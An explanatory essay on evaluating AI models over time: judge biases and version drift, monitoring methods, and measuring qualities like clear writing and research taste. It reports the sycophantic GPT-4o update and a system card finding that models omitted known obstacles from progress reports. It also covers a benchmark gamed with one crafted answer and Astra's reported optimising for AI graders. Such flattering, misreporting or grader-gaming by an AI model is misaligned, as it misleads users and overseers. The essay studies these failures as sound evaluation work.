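The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the grader twice, with the answers swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. An unchanged model then comes out even on average. But swapping can't recover the information lost to the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the grader. If 53% of verdicts depend only on the order, a real preference of 60% to 40% for the old answers shrinks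 to about 55% to 45% once those pairs count as ties, with half a win for each side.

### Longer answers

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

A GPT-4 judge can favor an answer for being more detailed. AlpacaEval is a fixed set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to be concise in one test and to give as much detail as possible in another. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 64.3%.

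Their correction resembles Arena's style control. It predicts the judge's choice from three things: which model wrote the answer, how long the answer is and how hard the prompt is. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta_{\text{length}}) + \text{prompt}\big)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is the difference in length, scaled by how much it usually varies, and $\phi$ is the weight that the judge gives to it. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. Once the software has fitted the formula, it sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long. The concise answers then won 41.9% and the detailed ones 51.6%. If a provider told its model to be brief, the uncorrected score could therefore fall by 27 points and the corrected one by eight.

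The evidence on newer judges is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges still preferred answers that had been lengthened but not improved, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was neutral. A correlation across ordinary answers may not reveal such a preference, because the answers differ in many other ways. A tester can check for it by padding a few dozen stored answers and seeing whether the judge raises their marks.

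### A judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. Such a bias is hard to measure because a judge may give its own answers higher marks when they are in fact better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed this by comparing a judge's marks for its own answers with trusted marks for the same answers.

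In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 positions on average. If all eight are equally biased, about 0.15 of that gap comes from the method, because a model that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. The bias was slightly stronger when the names were hidden than when they were shown, so hiding them does not remove it.

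If a judge favors its own model family by a constant amount, the bias cancels out when a tracker compares a model with its own past, but it can distort the comparison if the provider replaces the model. For example, if a host silently sent requests for a Claude model to a GPT model, a GPT judge might well record an improvement. Ansari and colleagues recommend using a panel of judges from several model families.

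All of these biases are unintentional, but people can also exploit a judge on purpose. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, reached an 86.5% win rate on the length-corrected AlpacaEval by giving the same specially designed answer to every prompt.

### When the judge itself changes

A judge accessed by product name can change without notice, just like the model it grades, and the effect can be large. Guo gave the same 24 ICLR submissions and the same prompt to five versions of Claude Opus, all released between February and September 2026. Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers as worth accepting. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7 and 54% for Opus 4.8, then dropped to 17% for Opus 5 and 12% for Opus 5.5. Human reviewers had favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews. On 183 other randomly drawn submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points between Opus 4.6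 and Opus 5.5, and no paper moved up. When Guo ran each of these two versions again on the first set, the verdict changed on only one paper.

A tracker that always used the latest Opus as its judge would have recorded a sharp drop in the quality of papers that had not changed. The stricter judge, Opus 5.5, was not obviously wrong. In a standardised rewrite of the reviews, it listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6 listed 12, and another model found that the text supported most of the weaknesses on each list. When both judges were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

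The software that runs the judge can also affect its ratings. Guo ran these models through Claude Code, and when he replaced its system prompt with a single line, Opus 4.6's share fell from 82% to 57%, while Opus 5.5's ratings all stayed the same. An update to the harness could therefore change one judge's standards but not another's.

A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, so testers can't correct for a version change by assuming that newer judges are harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models that scored the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score but wrote a different explanation for each, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the repeated scores.

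Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change. If every score shifts by a similar amount, the tester can recalibrate. If answers change places in the ranking, no formula can convert old scores into new ones, so the tester has to regrade the old answers. If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, $s + t - 1$ is close to zero and the tester should not use that judge. They propose using about 200 test calls to identify the kind of change before the new judge grades anything that matters.

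### Separating the judge's change from the model's

The simplest protection is to freeze the judge. A tester can download an open model and keep its weights, prompt and settings unchanged for years. A dated snapshot of a commercial model is the next best option, but the provider can retire it. Even a frozen judge may become less accurate as the answers change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on strong models' answers lost accuracy when they graded weaker ones, as a tracker's judge would have to do if the tested model really got worse.

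A tester should therefore also save the baseline answers and have the current judge regrade them in every run. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ be the original score of the old answers, $q'_{\text{old}}$ their score from today's judge and $q'_{\text{new}}$ the score of today's answers. Then

$$q'_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(q'_{\text{new}} - q'_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{(q'_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{old}})}_{\text{change in the judge}}$$

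In the earlier example, the score fell from 65% to 63% because the grader had become stricter. Today's grader would also give the old answers 63%, so none of the fall would be due to the model. If the old answers still scored 65%, the two-point fall would be due to the model, subject to the usual margin of error. Regrading is cheap because the tracked model doesn't have to answer again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong grader and short answers, so regrading 1,500 stored answers would cost about $2.30.

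This method can still fail if the new judge is biased toward the new model's style. Having people mark a sample of answers helps, because their marks show whether the judge's errors have changed, not just its average score. The sample should include answers from both the old and the new version of the model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports a modest check in which two of its authors marked 235 answers. The GPT-4o judge agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%.

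A sample of that size is large enough to expose a poor judge but too small to detect a slight change in a good one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $t$ from 0.80 to 0.85, a tester needs the judge to regrade about 310 bad answers, assuming 10% of its verdicts on them change. If 40% of answers are bad, people have to mark nearly 800 to find that many. They have to do this only once, because the same marks can be reused for every later check.

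Li turned this idea into a continuous monitor. The judge grades a stream of new answers, and after every fifth one it also regrades an answer from a fixed set of 200 that people have marked. If its marks on the fixed set move away from the human ones, the judge must have changed, because the answers and the human marks stay the same. Li simulated a silent update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 trials on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 marked answers and a check after every twentieth new one, it detected the switch in four of 60 trials on chat answers and four of 60 on summaries.

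Li also gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores and made the product seem to get worse. The monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 trials on chat answers. In half of those trials the product had really got worse too, but the monitor attributes a drop to the judge alone when both alarms sound close together. The tester would still have to repair the judge and check the product again. A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on the latest results each time a new one arrives. On the chat answers, that raised a false alarm in 75% of the trials in which neither the judge nor the product had changed.

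## Can qualities that resist counting be tracked?

Testers can track qualities such as clear writing and good judgment, but much less precisely than a pass rate. The usual mistake is to measure something easier to count instead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, had some of the best test scores of any model but got some of the worst reviews.

### Full marks and bad reviews

Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI 3, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). ifanr's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026) reports that Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

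Several people with early access disliked Astra. 凤凰网 reported that the developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model launch ever. He had Astra work on ts-rust, his project to rewrite TypeScript in the programming language Rust. In seven days it made no improvements. It focused on a request in the prompt to make the program smaller, and slowed the compiler by 56%. When Browne told it to forget about size and work on speed, it changed nothing for four days.

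On another job, building a new level for a video game, Astra stopped after two hours to ask whether "r24's reviewer" should write its clip to 24_g521.mp4 or 24_p11.mp4. Browne set up a second agent to check whether Astra had got stuck on another question like this. Testers at the media company Every also found that Astra stopped too early and that it compressed its sentences until they were hard to read.

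Astra also received praise, some of it from the same people. Browne thought it an excellent reviewer of code and world-class at 3D work and games. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers liked its unconventional solutions. ifanr thought the criticism a little unfair and pointed to Astra's first place on a 3D test. Its rating there was 150 points above its predecessor's, which on the usual scale means winning about 70% of comparisons between the two. One developer's scene of a fishing boat among glaciers took Astra 41 minutes and cost $8.20, while Fable 5.2 took nearly two hours and cost $81.10.

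Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback had been negative. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who conceded on launch day that the company had "more work ahead" on making its models nice to work with.

A detailed review can prove that a failure happens. Browne's account leaves little doubt that Astra can stall for days, and similar reports from other testers make it unlikely that the problem is peculiar to one odd project. But a handful of reviews can't show how often Astra stalls, or whether it is worse than the model it replaced. Browne had already spent more than $300,000 worth of tokens on ts-rust without any OpenAI model making real progress. Claude Opus then finished the job in under two weeks. So Astra's failure is evidence that it trails Claude on this project, but not that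 it is worse than its predecessor.

The reviewers may not have tested the model that customers got, either. According to Keverenge, Codex lead Thibault Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. This explanation suited OpenAI, but a reviewer who had saved the prompts and starting files could have checked it by running the same jobs again.

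Browne also predicted that by the fifth day people would be posting that Astra had been made dumber. He said this at launch, before OpenAI had had time to change anything, so posts like that would be poor evidence of a silent change.

### What clear writing consists of

Researchers call a quality such as "clear writing" a construct because they cannot observe it directly and infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after.

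*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examines whether language-model benchmarks measure the qualities they claim to. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences. They found weak links between the tasks and those qualities, and only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. The review ends with a checklist for designers of new benchmarks, which includes defining the quality before choosing the tasks.

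A coding agent's progress report can reasonably be called clear if the intended reader finds the main point quickly, understands it on one reading and can act on it correctly. To achieve this, the report has to explain any name the reader hasn't met, put the important result where the reader will see it, keep the links between causes and effects, and include everything that matters and nothing else.

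The usual substitutes, or proxies, capture only some of this. Length is the cheapest. On OpenAI's internal GDPval v2 test, Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor with 22% fewer output tokens, according to ifanr, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results with fewer tokens as a benefit. Cutting padding does make writing clearer. Cutting the words that connect one idea to the next saves tokens too, and produces the compressed sentences that Every's testers complained about. (Output tokens include the model's reasoning, so the saving need not have come from the final text.)

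Readability formulas are a little more elaborate. The best known, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the lengths of sentences and words:

$$\text{score} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A higher score means easier reading. The sentence "The build failed because the cache was stale, so we cleared it and ran the tests again" has 17 words and 19 syllables, and scores 95. Splitting it into "The build failed. The cache was stale. We cleared it. We ran the tests again." raises the score to 113, but the reader no longer learns that the stale cache caused the failure. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

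Votes come closer to the reader's experience, but a reader can vote only on how clear the text seemed. Someone who has misunderstood a smooth, confident summary will probably rate it highly. Rubric scores add up marks for separate features, so a report that puts its conclusion first and defines every term can earn full marks even if it explains the wrong problem.

A more direct test is to have people use the text. The tester gives each reader a progress report and asks what is finished, what is blocked and what the reader should do next. The share of correct answers is a count, like a pass rate, but it measures something much closer to the definition. This test takes more time than a vote, and the tester must know the right answers. Astra's question about the two video files would fail it, whatever its readability score.

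### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI made the best-documented mistake of this kind on April 25, 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI reported on May 2 that its offline evaluations, which ran fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update, and later called this the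 wrong decision.

Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

A larger A/B test would have made matters worse by giving OpenAI more confidence in the same wrong answer. The test measured users' approval reliably, but approval was a poor guide to whether the advice was good for them. An arena might well have favoured the update for the same reason. The expert testers' unease was better evidence, but OpenAI did not publish how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy before every release, a company can't hold back each one, but it can ask them for examples of what bothers them and write a test that counts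 how often those recur.

OpenAI did this afterwards for sycophancy. In August 2025, it reported that on prompts designed to draw out sycophantic replies, the share of such replies fell from over 14% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5. It also gave a preliminary estimate that sycophancy in real conversations had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Outside researchers found a way to measure sycophancy without deciding who was right. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues gave models accounts of a moral conflict from the people on each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. At least some of those assurances must have been false, since both accounts described the same conflict. A tracker could run such pairs every week and count how often a model tells both sides they are not in the wrong.

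When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored the old one for paying customers within days. These users had lost something they valued, even though the same change counted as an improvement on the sycophancy score. Warmth and sycophancy are different qualities, so a tester who wants to know how an update changed a model's manner needs to measure both.

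### Four ways to compare old and new

All of the methods below need material saved from before the change.

| Method | What to save | What it detects best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind choice between old and new answers | Answers | A general shift in what readers prefer | Rewards flattery and polish |
| Yes-or-no rubric | Answers and the rubric | Failures that somebody has already described | Misses everything else |
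| Expert panel | Answers, marks and reasons | Weak substance and unfamiliar faults | Few judgments and low agreement |
| Traces of behaviour | Session logs | Changes in how an agent works | Depends on the mix of tasks |

In a blind comparison, the tester shows readers an old answer and a new answer to the same prompt, side by side, in random order and without labels, and asks which is better. Nobody has to define the quality in advance, and any shift in the readers' standards affects both answers equally. If the new version is slightly worse and readers choose it 45% of the time, about 780 choices are enough to detect the decline four times in five. If they choose it 40% of the time, about 200 are enough. The choices should cover many prompts, because 200 opinions about one pair of answers are weak evidence about the model in general.

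*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) informally compares models by their drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison keeps each model's drawings, and shows twelve in a grid, one for each of four OpenAI models at three levels of effort. Astra's newest pelican has more detailed feathers than the older ones. But the comparison isn't blind, because the drawings are labelled, and there is only one drawing per setting.

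Language models replace human readers less well in judging creative writing than in checking facts. *LitBench* (Fein and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 2,480 pairs of stories that readers had already compared. The best model without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers 73% of the time, and judges trained for the task reached 78%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of texts matched for length and factual accuracy, so that judges could not rely on either. Language models without special training agreed with people only 53.9% of the time, while a type of judge trained to reason before choosing reached 81.8%. A tester who wants to track style should therefore first try a judge on some pairs that people have already compared.

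A rubric breaks one large question into many small ones. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024) split creativity in short stories into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and whether the characters are complex. Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Stories from *The New Yorker* passed about 85% of the tests, while stories by the language models of the time passed between 9% and 30%. The experts' agreement on individual tests was moderate (kappa 0.41). When language models applied the same tests, their verdicts did not correlate with the experts', so the tests were still not easy to automate.

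A rubric is useful for tracking because it shows what changed. If a model's reports still state the result first but no longer explain file names, the score for that item falls while the others hold steady. A vote would show only that readers liked the reports less. A rubric for Astra could include an item on whether someone who had not watched the session could answer the agent's question.

Traces can be used to track these qualities without asking for anyone's opinion. The spring 2026 audit of Claude Code counted how many files the model read before each edit, as a sign of care. Similar counts could cover some of the complaints about Astra: how often a session ends with the job unfinished, how often a user has to restart it, and how often the user replies by asking what the model's last message meant. The last count is a rough measure of how often the model writes unclearly, based on messages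 users send as they work.

However, a higher count can be better or worse. In results that Mowshowitz quoted from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test called GDPx, four times the previous best. One reason was that it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. But when Astra stopped to ask Browne about a file name, it held up the whole job. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the questions to find out whether an increase is an improvement or a fault.

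### Experts on research proposals

Expert panels should be the best judges of substance, but they often disagree, and much of their value depends on how the tester collects their opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this for a quality that is especially hard to count, the ability to judge which projects are worth doing, or "research taste".

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

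Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments the researcher reported making with strong confidence, but 49% across all levels of confidence, so discussion alone did not raise it. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that other researchers agreed with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

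Claude Fable 5 matched the labels most often, at 60% of the time, and almost all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. In November 2026 Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

These numbers need some care. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a model that guessed could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The labels also contain mistakes, which puts a limit on any score. Suppose that two equally good judges each pick the better proposal with probability $r$, independently of each other. They agree with probability

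$$r^2 + (1-r)^2$$

Agreement of 77% means that $r$ is about 0.87. A judge who was always right would then match the labels only 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it was right about 64% of the time. The filtering probably makes the labels better than an average researcher's opinion, so a judge who was always right would likely match them somewhat more than 87% of the time.

A model can also score below chance because it consistently applies a different standard from the experts', rather than because its judgment is poor. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. The likely reason, according to Baig and colleagues, is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the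 question, although they had the same instruction as the researchers not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Astra's low score could have a similar cause, or it could be bad luck.

Some readers of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected to its comparison of models with people. One commented that the researchers could discuss their judgments while the models could not. One of the study's three researchers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes of a researcher's time, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

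The test is too small to detect small declines in a model. If a fifth of the answers differ between two runs, comparing one run before an update with one after it would reliably detect only a fall of about 13 points or more, such as Fable 5 dropping from 60% to 47%. Repeating the runs would reduce the noise on these 92 pairs, but the pairs come from only 50 proposals and ten people's opinions.

### Two tests of taste with opposite answers

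Psychologists have long used two checks on construct validity. Two tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergence), and a test should not merely repeat the results of tests of other qualities (discrimination). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

Tests of research taste fail the first check in Astra's case. Astra leads *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models' "experimental research taste" with that of human experts, but scores below chance on TASTE. Mowshowitz suspects that TasteVal measures something closer to experimental design, and that leaked answers may have raised Astra's score. Alternatively, both tests may work, and designing a good experiment may be a different skill from choosing between proposals. In either case, one score can't support the claim that Astra has better research taste than its predecessor.

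*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) defines taste differently again. It asks models to choose between possible next steps for 19 published papers, in 80 pairs, and compares each choice with the one the human researchers wrote down, without treating the human choice as correct. A model can agree with the researchers, disagree with them consistently, or change its answer when the options swap places. This suits tracking well because if an update turns many steady choices into unsteady ones, the model's judgment has become less dependable, whichever option was better.

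### Can the parts add up to the whole?

People who build these tests disagree about how far to break down qualities like good writing or good judgment. Some think these qualities consist of parts that a tester can check one at a time, and that they seem indefinable mostly because nobody has finished listing the parts. Others think the parts leave out what matters most.

The causes of disagreement in TASTE partly support the first view. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found the text confusing or didn't know of earlier work, and a checklist could help with all of these. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. A longer checklist would not settle these disagreements, because two people could agree on every item and still choose different proposals.

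The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with Astra, provides a better argument for checking the parts of a quality. It includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A progress report that omits an obstacle serves its reader badly, even if it is well written. A test built for the purpose detected this decline in one part of clear reporting before the public had used the model.

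*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the other side. It collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, and experts compared some of these with papers published in 2026 without knowing which were AI-written. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success. Presentation is the easiest quality to put in a rubric, and a rubric that weighted it equally with everything else would have made the AI proposals look better than the experts thought they were.

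Training makes the problem worse, because a company can train a model on whatever a rubric rewards. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that this often isn't what the user wanted. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that companies across the industry know how to raise a score but find it much harder to know which score is worth raising. A rubric that nobody trains on should stay useful for longer, for the same reason that private prompts do.

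Scoring separate qualities makes the most sense when the fault is already known. Once someone has described sycophancy or unexplained file names, a tester can count them easily and detect small changes. But OpenAI's testers sensed that GPT-4o was off before the company had a release test that could have identified why, and Astra's reviewers found its strange questions by trying to finish a job. To catch faults like these, someone has to read the whole answer and be free to object to anything in it. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) allows some of that freedom by using experts' choices between whole items as its main measure and separate scores as a secondary one. A tester could do the same on a small budget by running a monthly blind comparison of 50 pairs of old and new answers, with each reader writing a sentence to explain each choice. Fifty choices are too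 few to detect a slight decline, but if six readers independently mention the same new annoyance, the tester can add it to the rubric.
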